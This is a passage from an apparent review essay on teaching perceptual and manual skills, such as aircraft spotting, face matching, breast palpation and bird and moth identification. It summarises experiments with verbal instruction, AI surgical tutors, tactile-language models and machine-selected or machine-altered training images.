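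The pigeons also learned to spot tiny calcium deposits in breast X-rays, though less reliably. Over the last four days of testing they averaged 72% correct on new images and 84% on familiar ones. The researchers then trained them to tell benign breast masses from malignant ones on X-rays, which is difficult even for radiologists. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images the birds scored 50% on the first day and averaged 44% after that, which shows that they had memorised the training images without learning to tell the two kinds of mass apart.

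So language is not necessary for learning to sort some medical images that people study for years. The pigeons did need labelled examples, which a pathologist had to choose, and about 2,000 trials to learn the first set. The tissue slides were also fairly clear cases. The pigeons may have failed with masses because the difference was subtle, because each bird practised on only 20 examples, or both. Nobody tested whether a sentence of explanation would have helped people with the same masses, so the experiments provide little evidence about the value of explanation where it is possible.

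### Features or whole shapes in aircraft spotting

Military instructors argued for decades over how much to explain. In 1940 Britain feared invasion and needed people who could tell friendly planes from enemy ones. Some amateur spotters were skilled at this, but according to Horsey they had no idea how they had learned or how to teach anyone else.

The first aircraft identification courses relied on verbal descriptions. Vicory (1968), in *A Brief History of Aircraft Identification Training*, describes the WEFT system, named after wings, engines, fuselage and tail. Trainees memorised what these parts looked like on each plane, usually from silhouettes of its front, side and underside. The system emphasised features that already had names, such as "swept back" wings, which often did not distinguish similar planes. Trainees also got little practice in identifying planes, and could recite a plane's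 description without being able to recognise it in the sky.

Samuel Renshaw of Ohio State University thought people should learn to recognise a plane by its whole shape rather than by its parts. From 1942 his students practised on images of whole planes flashed on a screen, eventually for as little as a hundredth of a second. He believed short flashes forced them to take in the total shape. The US Navy adopted the method that year, and the Army's air force soon followed with its own version.

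In a wartime experiment that Vicory recounts, cadets who practised with pictures shown for a full second did as well as those trained on flashes of a fiftieth of a second, except when the test used the fastest flashes. The crews did not need to recognise planes that quickly, because they could usually see a plane long before it came within range.

Another wartime experiment came closer to testing what words add to practice. Two groups of cadets practised with the same planes for the same time. Instructors pointed out distinctive features to one group and talked only about overall shape to the other. The group that heard about features did slightly better. Cadets in the other group could still read about features in manuals outside class, which may have narrowed the gap. Their instructors reported that they kept asking how to tell a plane from another that closely resembled it, and that seeing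 both planes on the screen did not satisfy them because they wanted to be told the difference.

In the 1960s, researchers working for the US Army built a plane-recognition course that combined instruction on distinguishing features with practice. They grouped 16 planes by similarity and showed similar ones side by side in pairs, from the same angle. Each soldier had to name the planes and say how they differed. The class then practised identifying single pictures, with the correct name shown a few seconds later, and moved on only when it averaged 80% correct. By the sixteenth session, it averaged 95%.

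On smaller pictures taken from new angles, these soldiers identified 61% of the planes, compared with 20% for soldiers from the Army's existing course. The new course had spent 2.3 times as long on each plane. Vicory doubted that the extra time was decisive but acknowledged that nobody had tested this. The drop from 95% to 61% also shows how much a test on familiar views can overstate what soldiers have learned. In later work for the Army, *Studies of Aircraft Recognition Training* (Whitmore, 1972) found that viewing a plane for five seconds instead of one made an important difference only for the most similar planes.

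### Telling people where to look on a face

People who check identity photographs at work get plenty of practice but seldom find out when they were wrong. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with the people presenting them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test, they did no better than students.

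Employers usually try to improve their staff's face comparison with a training course. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven courses used by police forces, passport offices and other agencies. All eleven taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature. They then tested trainees on new pairs of photographs before and after four of the courses. Two one-hour online courses made no difference to students' accuracy. A half-day course made no difference to the accuracy of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, although 93% of them believed they had improved.

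A three-day course for a British police service did a little better. Trainees improved on a standard test with clear studio photographs, reaching 93%. On pairs of one good and one poor photograph, like those in their casework, they scored 72% afterwards, compared with 71% for students who had taken courses already known not to work.

Like the WEFT system, these courses supply words for every part without identifying which parts matter most. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, tried to add that information, using the chick study as their model. They started with facial examiners, specialists who compare faces slowly for criminal investigations and do it better than novices. In earlier work, examiners and novices had rated how similar each of 11 features looked in pairs of photographs. The researchers then calculated how well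 each feature's ratings predicted whether the photographs showed the same person. For examiners, ratings of the ears and facial marks such as freckles and scars were the best predictors. Novices said they relied more on the eyes and the shape of the face.

The new training took about six minutes. Novices viewed slides with instructions to concentrate on ears and facial marks, descriptions of what to compare, and examples. A second group got the same kind of slides about the mouth and face shape, which had been the least informative features for examiners. A third group learned about resolving conflicts.

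In an online experiment with 121 people, the group trained on ears and marks improved from 81% to 86% on unfamiliar pairs of clear photographs. The group trained on the mouth and face shape fell from 81% to 74%, and the third group did not change reliably. An earlier experiment with 60 students and different photographs also found a gain from training on the useful features, but no harm from training on the others. Towler and colleagues estimated that the training closed about half of the gap between novices and examiners. It mainly helped people notice when two photographs showed different people, and it produced no reliable overall gain when one photograph was of poor quality.

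In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) got a similar benefit for masked faces from training that took less than two minutes. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* (2022) extends the approach to fingerprints.

These are strong results for instruction, because the learners had to judge people they had not seen before. The results also depended heavily on the content of the instruction. Advice about the wrong features sounded just as reasonable, and 86% of the people whom it made less accurate on the clear photographs thought it had made them more accurate. A learner's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore poor evidence that she has learned to see anything. The same would apply to an explanation from a text-trained model.

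Correction can also help people compare faces. In *Feedback training for facial image comparison*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) told people whether each judgement was right, then tested them on new faces without feedback. The benefit carried over to the new faces, but specifically for people who had done badly on an initial test. Senior colleagues give facial examiners similar feedback, correcting their decisions and their analysis of features. Towler and colleagues suggest that this mentoring may explain examiners' skill better than the courses do, though they did not test this.

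### When describing gets in the way

Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognise, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the original experiment, which Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990. People watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed US states and capitals. When everyone tried to pick him out from eight photographs, those who had described him did 25% worse than those who had listed states and capitals.

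Later studies suggested that the effect might be much smaller, and many laboratories repeated the experiment together under a plan fixed in advance. *Registered Replication Report* (2014) found that people who described the robber straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick him out than people who had not described him. When people waited 20 minutes before describing him, they were 16% less likely. In a commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler took this as unequivocal support for the effect and argued that factors such as timing may explain why others had struggled to reproduce it.

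Describing a face sometimes improves memory for it, according to *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026). People can also learn a good deal about a face from someone else's description. In *Let's talk about faces* (2022), pairs of people each had one photograph and had to talk to each other to decide whether both showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% less than individuals who could see both photographs. They were too ready to conclude that the photographs matched, perhaps because a vague description of a nose fits many noses. Afterwards they were slightly worse at matching faces by eye, though they may just have been tired.

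Verbal overshadowing is weaker evidence against teaching by words than it may seem. The witnesses had to describe a remembered face in their own words, without knowing which features would distinguish it from the others in the line-up, while the readers of the chick sheet applied a description already checked against examples of both sexes to pictures in front of them. The overshadowing experiments are a better reason to be careful about asking learners to describe from memory something they have seen only once.

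### What decides whether a sentence is enough

A short instruction worked when it pointed to a difference that beginners could already see but had overlooked or undervalued. Biederman and Shiffrar explain why some differences suit short instructions better than others. A bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, and people easily tell straight from curved, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging length or how sharply something curves. Biederman and Shiffrar also give the example of drawings of seven Cold War tanks. If the back of the turret is completely rounded, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact, and otherwise to NATO. They were sure that readers could sort the drawings perfectly after that one sentence, but they didn't test this.

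By this standard, the length of a woodpecker's bill is a less convenient cue than the shape of a chick's bead. Rules that combine features are even less convenient. One of the tanks, for example, can be identified only by the combination of six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover. Biederman and Shiffrar say that such rules are extraordinarily difficult to learn. They accept that some categories may have no simple contrast, in which case people would have to compare a new case with examples they remember or weigh many cues at once. Even where a useful cue exists, somebody may first have to get it from experts and check it against pictures, as the researchers did in the chick and face studies.

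How much the rare cases matter depends on what the skill is for. The sexers estimated that they had needed 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They spent most of the extra time learning unusual types. One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of rare types could shorten this extra time. Trainees would still learn from examples, but they could study them together instead of waiting for them to hatch.

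One hatchery in the 1960s paid chick sexers one cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. At 99.4% accuracy, she would earn about 78 cents per hundred chicks. At the 89.8% that the instructed novices might have managed, she would owe the hatchery $2.67 per hundred. Accuracy of about 90% is useful for identifying woodpeckers at a feeder but too low for a job as a chick sexer.

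Written instruction also does not give novices an expert's speed. The novices' instructions were to work carefully, whereas professionals decide in about half a second. Practice does make people faster. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, students took 1.39 seconds to check whether a bird belonged to a named species on the second day and 0.75 seconds on the sixth. Horsey argues that people who have just learned a cue still apply it consciously, so becoming an expert must involve more than learning cues.

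But not every expert has to be fast. The aircraft spotters usually had time, and facial examiners do well by comparing faces slowly, part by part. Birdwatchers who recognise a species at a glance by its overall look, or "jizz", generally want the identification checked. Horsey describes a wading bird that none of the watchers present could identify by its jizz, and that stayed too far away for anyone to make out the details. When it landed close by, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

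## Skills of touch and handling

A birdwatching teacher can point to a bill that the beginner also sees, but a baker who presses dough to judge whether she has kneaded it enough cannot show an apprentice what she feels. The apprentice has to press the dough himself, and what he feels depends on how hard and fast he presses. Likewise, a medical student who presses too lightly on a patient's abdomen may feel none of what the doctor is describing. Collins would class much of this as somatic tacit knowledge.

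A physician teaching students to examine patients by touch can't feel what the students feel. *Development and Validation of a Wearable Softness Sensor Based on Fingernail Deformation* reports that skilled physicians find it extremely difficult to put into words how hard they press and what they sense, so students need a long time to learn the correct sensations. There may also be no single correct technique to describe. *Characterization of Medical Neck Palpation to Inform Design of Haptic Palpation Sensors* identified five hand movements that doctors use when they examine a neck. Some doctors used all five, and others used only one or two.

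Recordings of touch are also scarce. The survey *Tactile-based Multimodal Fusion in Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes datasets that pair touch recordings with language as still limited in scale, whereas birdwatchers have supplied millions of labelled photographs. A text-trained model can draw on many written accounts of how a lump feels but few recordings of fingers or sensors pressing one.

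### Finding lumps in silicone

Breast examination suits experiments because researchers can hide lumps of known size and hardness in a silicone model and count how many a person finds. The psychologist H. S. Pennypacker invented a line of these models and sold them with videotapes and booklets under the name MammaCare, so he had a commercial interest in the training. Salon's *The third breast* (1999) recounts a 1985 study in which 80 physicians found on average 44% of the lumps, the largest a centimetre across, in a model Pennypacker had designed.

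Part of the training in breast examination is easy to describe. In a common version, the learner covers the breast in vertical strips and presses at three depths. The rest is learning what a lump feels like. Stephenson, Adams and colleagues (1979) tried to separate the two in *Effects of certain training parameters on detection of simulated breast cancer*. They divided 42 women into 14 groups that differed in how much they practised, whether they had to follow a set search pattern, and whether the practice model contained lumps.

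All the forms of practice helped the women find more lumps, including ones they could not have detected before. No form was better than the others, so women who practised on a model without lumps did about as well as those who had lumps to feel. But with only about three women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Thirty-nine of the women then had a brief lesson in how to search, after which they found still more lumps and took longer over each examination. The lesson seems to have improved on practice alone, though some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

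Pennypacker's group also tested whether training on silicone carries over to real tissue. In *Improved detection of human breast lesions following experimental training* (Hall, Adams and colleagues, 1980), 20 trainees examined six women who had 13 benign lumps between them, then examined them again after either 20 to 30 minutes of training or an unrelated activity. Training increased the share of lumps they found, but it also led them to report more lumps where there were none.

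A learner can find more lumps and raise more false alarms without getting better at telling a lump from normal tissue. Suppose a trainee at first finds 50% of the real lumps and reports a lump in 10% of the lump-free places she checks, and after training those rates rise to 70% and 22%. Her d′, the measure used in the experiment with owls and wading birds, is about 1.3 both times, so she has only become more willing to report a lump. Hall and colleagues' trainees were more confident about their correct detections than about their false alarms, which suggests that they could feel some difference. The researchers still concluded that learners needed better training in telling lumps from the normal unevenness of breast tissue.

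A better physical model can reduce false alarms. Gerling, Weissman and colleagues (2003), in *Effectiveness of a dynamic breast examination training model*, built a silicone breast with artificial ribs, artificial muscle and 15 lumps of adjustable hardness. They compared it with a traditional model in an experiment with 48 medical students.

| Average change after training | Adjustable model | Traditional model |
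|---|---|---|
| Lumps found | +1.35 | +0.60 |
| False alarms | −0.70 | +0.42 |
| Lumps found on the model the student had not trained on | +1.17 | +0.17 |

The new model differed from the old one in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped. But a more thorough search is unlikely to reduce false alarms, so these students had probably learned something about how lumps feel.

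Practice can also make people sensitive to smaller differences. *Pelvic Palpatory Tests in Manual Therapy and Osteopathy* reports a pilot study in which 89 volunteers used the virtual haptic back, the simulator for students of manual diagnosis. At first they could pick out a region only if it differed from its surroundings by at least 40% in how easily it gave way under pressure. After eight practice sessions they could detect a difference of 11%. They practised and took the test on the same simulator, so the result doesn't show how well they would do with a patient.

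None of these experiments measured how much of the improvement came from searching well and how much from feeling examples. Instruction seems to make learners more thorough, while examples help them tell a lump from what surrounds it. Everyone who trained had something to press, so the results don't show what a description alone would achieve. The breast-examination experiments compared people before and after training, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

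Other trials of breast-examination training measured outcomes that are weak evidence about touch. In *Effects of an Integrated Breast Self-Examination Education Program*, women had a 30-minute individual lesson with a wearable silicone simulator. The study measured their knowledge and health beliefs, but a woman could score well on both and still miss a lump. Teaching the skill does not necessarily save lives either. *Breast Self-Examination Does Not Reduce Mortality* (2003) summarises a trial in Shanghai that assigned 132,979 women to training in self-examination and 133,085 to a control group.

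### AI tutors in simulated surgery

A simulator can record how a student's hands move, even though a machine cannot feel what the student feels. Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have used a brain-surgery simulator to build AI tutors. The student removes a virtual tumour with a suction tool in the dominant hand and forceps in the other, and the handles push back as real tissue would.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) reports an early randomised trial with 70 medical students. Each student did five practice operations, with a five-minute break after each. During the breaks, one group had an AI tutor, another had a human instructor, and the third was told only to reflect and set goals. Everyone then did a longer, more realistic operation.

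The tutor used a statistical classifier, not a text-trained model, to compare students with experts on four measurements: the rate of bleeding, the greatest force on the forceps, the forceps' acceleration, and the distance between the two instruments' tips. It showed students how competent they were, along with short videos of good and poor performance on whatever they had not mastered. Students had to reach expert level on bleeding and force before moving on to the other two measurements.

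A second program rated each operation from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Surgeons who did not know which group a student was in also rated videos of the final operation on a seven-point scale.

| Group | Program's score, first practice | Program's score, fifth practice | Surgeons' rating, final operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | −0.57 | 0.14 | 4.63 |
| Human instructor | −0.60 | −0.62 | 4.40 |
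| No feedback | −0.53 | −0.56 | 3.86 |

The program's scores strongly favoured the AI tutor, including in the final operation, but the differences in the surgeons' overall ratings could be chance. The program scored the same kind of measurements that the tutor taught, which the human instructors did not know. The instructors were also at a disadvantage because they were senior trainees who watched the student's screen remotely and chose their advice from a prepared list.

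The tutor also changed aspects of students' technique that it did not teach. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, compared students from the AI-tutor and no-feedback groups with 14 neurosurgeons. They found that 52 other measurements had changed in the tutored students but not in those without feedback. Some changes were improvements, such as removing less healthy tissue, which brought the tutored students within the neurosurgeons' range. But their dominant hand, for which the tutor had given no target, slowed to a speed further from the neurosurgeons' range. They also removed the tumour more slowly than the students without feedback.

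Fazlollahi and colleagues tested 180 measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these changes may be due to chance. About nine would be expected even if the tutor had no effect. The slower hand movements may also matter less than they seem to, because the surgeons rated the tutored students' economy of movement higher than that of students without feedback. Still, a tutor that rewards care in a few measurable ways can make students too cautious in others.

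In a later trial, the human instructors taught in person, which removed one of their disadvantages. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* describes 97 trainees split into three groups, which received feedback from an AI during the operation, instruction from an expert in the room, or no real-time feedback. The AI group had the best composite performance score. Again, surgeons who did not know which group each trainee was in rated the AI's and the expert's students about the same, at 4.30 and 4.11 respectively.

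The ranking of human and AI teaching changed when the human teacher could use the AI's data. In a randomised trial by Giglio and colleagues (2025), students whose expert instructor used AI data to tailor the teaching performed better than students taught by the AI tutor alone. They also transferred more of the skill to another task and scored better on bleeding and risk of injury. Dinerstein writes in *Scalpels, Simulators, and Struggle* that the machine's data included the healthy tissue and tumour removed, blood loss, and the force and speed of each instrument. The trial suggests that such measurements help a teacher who can decide which of a student's faults to address and how to explain them.

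*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pools four studies with 268 participants and finds a modest advantage for AI tutoring, with experts rating AI-tutored students 0.20 points higher than students taught by people. The review rates the certainty of this finding as low. It also finds that AI tutoring added more of the mental effort that comes from how material is presented.

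The final operation in the 2022 trial was a fair test of learning in one respect, because students did a new task without feedback. But they did it right after practice and in the same simulator. The trial therefore shows that students can improve quickly at handling simulated instruments. It does not show that they gained a lasting skill with patients.

### Correcting a movement on video

Most manual work has no simulator, so a general-purpose model would have to rely on a camera. In *FormCoach*, Zuo, Delmas and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could correct people's exercise technique from video. They used 1,700 pairs of clips covering 22 exercises, each pair showing a user and an expert doing the same movement. Human experts had written a correction of fewer than 15 words for each pair, and the models had to do the same.

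The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 94% for giving clear, actionable advice but only 58% for accuracy. In 74% of cases it mentioned a fault that was not there, and most of the other models did so in over 90%. For one squat, the expert told the user to place the feet wider and push the knees outwards. GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same advice, but two other models told the user to keep the back straight, which would suit almost any squat. Models did best on simple upper-body movements and worst on fast, whole-body exercises with several positions, such as burpees.

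These figures need some caution, partly because GPT-4.1 also graded the answers, including its own, by comparing each comment with the expert's. It may have counted a real fault as invented when the expert, limited to a few words, had commented on something else. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Zuo and colleagues did not test whether anyone's technique improved. Even so, clear advice that is often wrong is especially dangerous for beginners, who cannot tell which corrections to ignore.

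A camera also misses much of what matters in touch. It can show where a doctor's fingers are, but it gives only indirect signs of how hard they are pressing and doesn't record what the doctor feels.

### Touch sensors joined to language models

Some researchers are trying to give models a sense of touch. In many robots' touch sensors, a camera behind a soft pad films how the pad deforms when it presses on something. A model can process these pictures much as it processes photographs. *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (Guo, 2025) describes a system that converts a photograph of an object and a picture from a touch sensor into the same numerical form as text. A language model then uses all three to describe how hard, elastic and rough the object is.

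The work has grown quickly in 2026. *Touch-R1* (2026) introduces a collection of more than a million paired touch recordings from four kinds of sensor. A small model trained on it beat GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, by an average of 24.7% on the researchers' own test. *TactEx* (2026) presents a robot that judges an object's hardness or a fruit's ripeness by touch and explains its judgement in words. *UniTac* (2026) describes a model that can tell a CD's hard, polished surface from a plush toy's soft fuzz.

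A person, and perhaps a model, could tell a CD from a plush toy by looking, so *TouchBench* (2026) separates questions that a picture could answer from those that need touch. Touch sensors also vary, and *TouchThinker* (2026) points out that most datasets cover only one to three types, so a model may mistake a quirk of the sensor for a property of the object.

These projects test how well a machine perceives, and the machine gives its result in words. An apprentice who is told that one pear is softer than another learns which pear is softer but not how to feel the difference. The machine could still help her practise by giving the right answer after she has guessed. To correct her technique, it would also need data on what her fingers were doing. The fingernail sensor is a step towards that, because it measures how the nail deforms and how the finger moves while leaving the fingertip free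 to feel.

So far, people have learned from words the parts of a manual skill that can be stated as a plan, such as which area to cover and how deeply to press. Students have learned to control force and movement from measurements when a device could record their hands, though sometimes they became slower. In the breast-examination trials, people learned to tell a lump from normal tissue only when they had something to press. A text-trained model could talk a student through the search pattern, but she would still need the silicone breast to learn what a lump feels like.

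## Experiments in which machines teach people to tell things apart

Most experiments in which machines teach people to tell things apart use pictures, because a computer can show a student thousands of photographs but cannot easily give her a lump to press. The programs that taught faces and skin diseases chose pictures based on the learner's mistakes or speed, which requires no information about what the pictures contain. Other researchers have used vision models, neural networks trained on labelled images, to determine which pictures to show and which part of each picture reveals the answer.

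### Pointing at the telling part

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (2018), Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues taught online workers to recognise five species of butterfly, three conditions of the retina in eye scans, or three handwritten Chinese characters. About 40 people took each version of each lesson. Each learner saw 20 pictures one at a time, choosing a name for each from a list and then seeing the correct name. The learner then named 20 new pictures without feedback.

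In some versions, the correct name came with a display that flickered between the picture and a copy with the important regions highlighted. To make these highlights, the researchers first trained a network to name the pictures. Such a network contains many detectors, each responding to some visual pattern wherever it appears. For each place in a picture, the program multiplied every detector's response by the weight the network gives that detector for the correct category, then added the results. The places with the highest totals had contributed most to the network's answer.

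The highlights on the butterfly images fell on a band on the Viceroy's wings and white spots on the Queen's, both of which people commonly use to identify these species. The network had learned only from pictures and species names, so it found these nameable cues without a description of them.

Some versions also chose which pictures to show instead of selecting them at random. The program modelled a learner as following one rule until it gives a wrong answer, then switching to another that fits the pictures she has seen. It picked the pictures that should reduce her errors most. In the version with highlights, it also favoured typical pictures whose highlights were compact and easy to read.

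| Lesson | Butterflies | Eye scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures, names only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random pictures, names and highlights | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Chosen pictures, names only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Chosen pictures, names and highlights | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |

Someone guessing would score 20% on the butterflies and 33% on the eye scans and the characters. Highlights on random pictures raised scores by about 12 percentage points on both the eye scans and the characters. The differences for butterflies are small enough to be chance, since each group had only about 40 people, who answered 20 questions apiece.

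The full system did badly with the Chinese characters because it gave every learner the same lesson, and the fourth picture in that lesson was a very unusual example. Most learners got that picture wrong and went on to do poorly with that character in the test. The network's measure of which characters look alike seems to have differed from people's. When Mac Aodha and colleagues replaced that measure with one based on how people had grouped the characters, and scored the clarity of the highlights by hand, the test score rose to 65.4%.

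The air cadets wanted to be told how one plane differed from another, which highlights on a single picture do not show. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, designed a program that looks for such differences between birds. It divides a picture of each bird into 49 squares. It then tries replacing the network's data for each square of the first picture with its data for each square of the second, and keeps the swap that moves the network's answer furthest towards the second species. For a Crested Auklet and a Red-faced Cormorant, it picked out the beak.

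The researchers used this program to teach 26 machine learning graduate students, who took about six short lessons each. Every lesson covered two bird species, labeled Alpha and Bravo. The student first sorted nine pictures while an example of each species was on the screen. After a mistake, the program marked the region that distinguished the two species. The student then sorted five more pictures without examples or feedback.

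Students who had seen the distinguishing regions scored 78.8% on these tests. Those who had seen ordinary highlights, which mark whatever mattered most for one species, scored 74.3%, and those who had only been told they were wrong, without explanation, scored 71.1%. These differences are weak evidence, because the advantage over no explanation was significant only at a confidence level of 87%, and the advantage over ordinary highlights only at 51%. The usual standard is 95%. In a smaller study of nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, marking the regions raised scores from 61.7% to 72.4%.

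In 2020 another team repeated the experiment with two harder species, the Hooded Warbler and the Kentucky Warbler, which people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Beforehand, every learner answered "Don't know" to all 20 test pictures. They then studied ten pairs of birds with everything darkened except the regions the program had selected. On 20 pictures without any visual aid, they averaged 95%. Learners who had studied the same kind of pairs with the whole picture lit averaged 77%, and those who had seen randomly chosen regions lit averaged 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The choice of regions therefore mattered, as did the choice of facial features that the novices in Towler and colleagues' experiments learned to compare.

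These systems taught by choosing pictures and pointing to parts of them, and the only words in the lessons were the names of the categories. Text can also direct a learner to a part, if the part has a name and the learner can find it. But the systems also needed many labelled pictures, 2,224 for the five kinds of butterfly, which a text-trained model would have to get from somewhere else.

A highlight can also improve people's answers without teaching them anything. Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, asked people which of five pictures showed the same species as another picture. Fifty participants of varied ability then retried the 2,407 questions they had got wrong, with a network's highlights on the bird, and got 53% right. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time, so the highlights probably helped. But people could see the highlights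 while they answered, so the result measures how well they did with help.

### Exaggerating the difference

In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) also altered the pictures. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary vision network give a wrong answer. The researchers trained their networks on images with such changes, which makes a network less prone to these errors and brings the features it uses closer to those that people use.

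For every picture, the network gives each possible category a score. The score for the correct category predicted how easy the picture was for people. In one experiment, 62 people saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose between 16 kinds, such as frog, bird and dog. When a picture that someone had named correctly was paired with one that someone had got wrong, the network's score was higher for the first about 72% of the time. Earlier measures of difficulty had predicted people's answers less well.

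The program can also use the scores to make a picture easier. It calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise the score of the correct category, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats the process. In the lessons it also lowered the scores of the rival categories. For a picture *x*, it looks for the change *δ* that maximises

score of the correct category for (*x* + *δ*) − average score of the other categories for (*x* + *δ*),

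while keeping the total size of *δ* below a limit. On the animal photographs, where the program only raised the correct score, this increased people's accuracy from 75% to as much as 84%. Standard tools that adjust lighting and contrast, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made no significant difference.

Talbot and colleagues then built lessons on four similar species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and two kinds of growth in the colon. They gave the moths and lesions Greek names such as "Ajax" and "Leda" so that learners could not guess anything from the real names. Each lesson had eight blocks of 16 pictures and gave the correct answer after each picture. In the first block, the program used only the easiest tenth of the pictures and altered them most strongly. Each new block allowed harder pictures and halved the limit on alteration, until the last two blocks contained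 unaltered pictures of any difficulty. A control group saw unaltered pictures at random throughout.

Everyone then took a test without feedback on 40 new, unaltered pictures. Most versions of the lesson had about 30 learners, and the control groups for moths and lesions had about 60. The researchers also tested the two methods separately, and tried each with the pictures in a mixed order.

| Lesson | Moths: test score | Moths: minutes of practice | Skin lesions: test score | Skin lesions: minutes of practice |
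|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 14.0 | 38% | 13.5 |
| Altered pictures, strongest first | 58% | 11.8 | 45% | 13.1 |
| Altered pictures, mixed order | 53% | 15.1 | 39% | 13.3 |
| Easier pictures, easiest first | 49% | 13.9 | 44% | 11.5 |
| Easier pictures, mixed order | 58% | 12.6 | 45% | 11.0 |
| Both methods | 60% | 11.1 | 47% | 10.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 33% to 72% are increases in people's margin above guessing, which would score 25% on moths and skin lesions. For skin lesions, the margin rose from about 13 percentage points to about 22. For the colon images, it rose by a third, and practice took 22% less time.

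Altered pictures helped more when the alterations started strong and then faded. Easier pictures helped at least as much in a mixed order as when the easiest came first. Using both methods saved time but did not reliably improve test scores compared with altered pictures alone or easier pictures in a mixed order.

The alterations seem to have exaggerated features that experts already use. They enlarged the wing spots of one moth and appeared to emphasise the irregular borders and multiple colours of melanomas. Talbot and colleagues trace another of these features, the dot in the middle of each wing of the moth *Idaea biselata*, to a description from 1767. Learners could therefore have been told in one sentence to look for the dot, but the experiment did not include a group that was told this, so it cannot show whether exaggerating a cue teaches more than naming it. The method would have a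 clear advantage where a difference has no name, since the program could still exaggerate it.

Exaggeration risks hiding how much harmless moles vary, because strongly altered pictures of them all tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs. Most of the lesion pictures showed pale skin, so learners might get a poor idea of how melanoma looks on darker skin. The learners took the test straight after practice. Even the best group put fewer than half of the skin lesions in the right category.

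### Feedback that a program writes

Teaching people about bumblebees has relied more on words. BeeWatch is a British project in which volunteers photograph bumblebees and use an online key to identify them as one of 22 species. An expert then checks each photograph. The experts told volunteers the correct name but rarely had time to explain why an answer was wrong, so Blake, Siddharthan and colleagues built a program to write the explanations (*Natural Language Generation for Nature Conservation*, 2012).

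The program works from the volunteer's answer and the expert's answer, without analysing the photograph. It looks up both species in a table of features that people compiled by hand, such as the colour pattern on each part of the body. It then writes a few sentences about which features the two species share and how their other features differ. If a volunteer mistook a Heath bumblebee for a Broken-belted bumblebee, for example, the program explained that the Heath has two yellow bands on its thorax and the Broken-belted only one. With 22 species there are 462 possible mistakes (22 × 21), too many for the charity to write an explanation for each.

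Some species match on every feature in the table. For example, the Moss carder bee and the Common carder bee differ only in the black hairs on the Common carder's abdomen, so the program uses a comparison that a person wrote. A text-trained model could produce similar explanations without the table, though it might get some of the features wrong. It would also need an expert to identify the bee in the photograph if it could not do so itself.

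van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders*, tested whether the explanations helped. Forty-eight biology students with no experience of bumblebees identified the bees in 20 photographs, using a two-page guide. After each answer, 21 of them saw only the correct name. The other 27 also saw an automatically written comparison between the species they had chosen and the correct one.

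Because some bees are harder to identify than others, the researchers compared the students' accuracy on each photograph with how often BeeWatch volunteers identify that species correctly. Students who saw only names did not improve overall, but those who also saw explanations did, and their accuracy approached that of the volunteers. Both groups got better at species that came up more than once.

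A second experiment spread 50 photographs over five sessions, about a week apart. As in the first experiment, students who got explanations identified more bees correctly. They were also more likely to keep taking part. But students could drop out at any time, so those who remained in each group may have differed in ability or interest.

These experiments come closer than the picture-based ones to showing what written teaching can add. Both groups practised on the same photographs and learned the correct answers, so the main difference between them was the written comparison, although in the first experiment they also sat in different rooms. The students identified each bee before they saw the feedback on it, so their improvement suggests that they applied something they had learned from earlier photographs. But they had a guide or key throughout, and van der Wal and colleagues did not test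 them without it, so they may only have learned to use it better.

Falk, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the ability of citizen scientists to identify bumblebee (Bombus) species*, compared volunteers' answers with experts' in the live BeeWatch project and a similar one, and found that volunteers had identified fewer than half of the bees correctly. The study did not compare volunteers who had the feedback with volunteers who did not, so it does not show that the feedback failed. The result does suggest that most people with a good key and some explanation still fall well short of an expert.

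*How well do you know your bumblebees?* (2020) describes a later practice tool from the same university, with more than 100 photographs at four levels of difficulty. Learners could use a key, get suggestions from an image-recognition program, and read automatically written feedback on their answers.

### Guidance from what experts do

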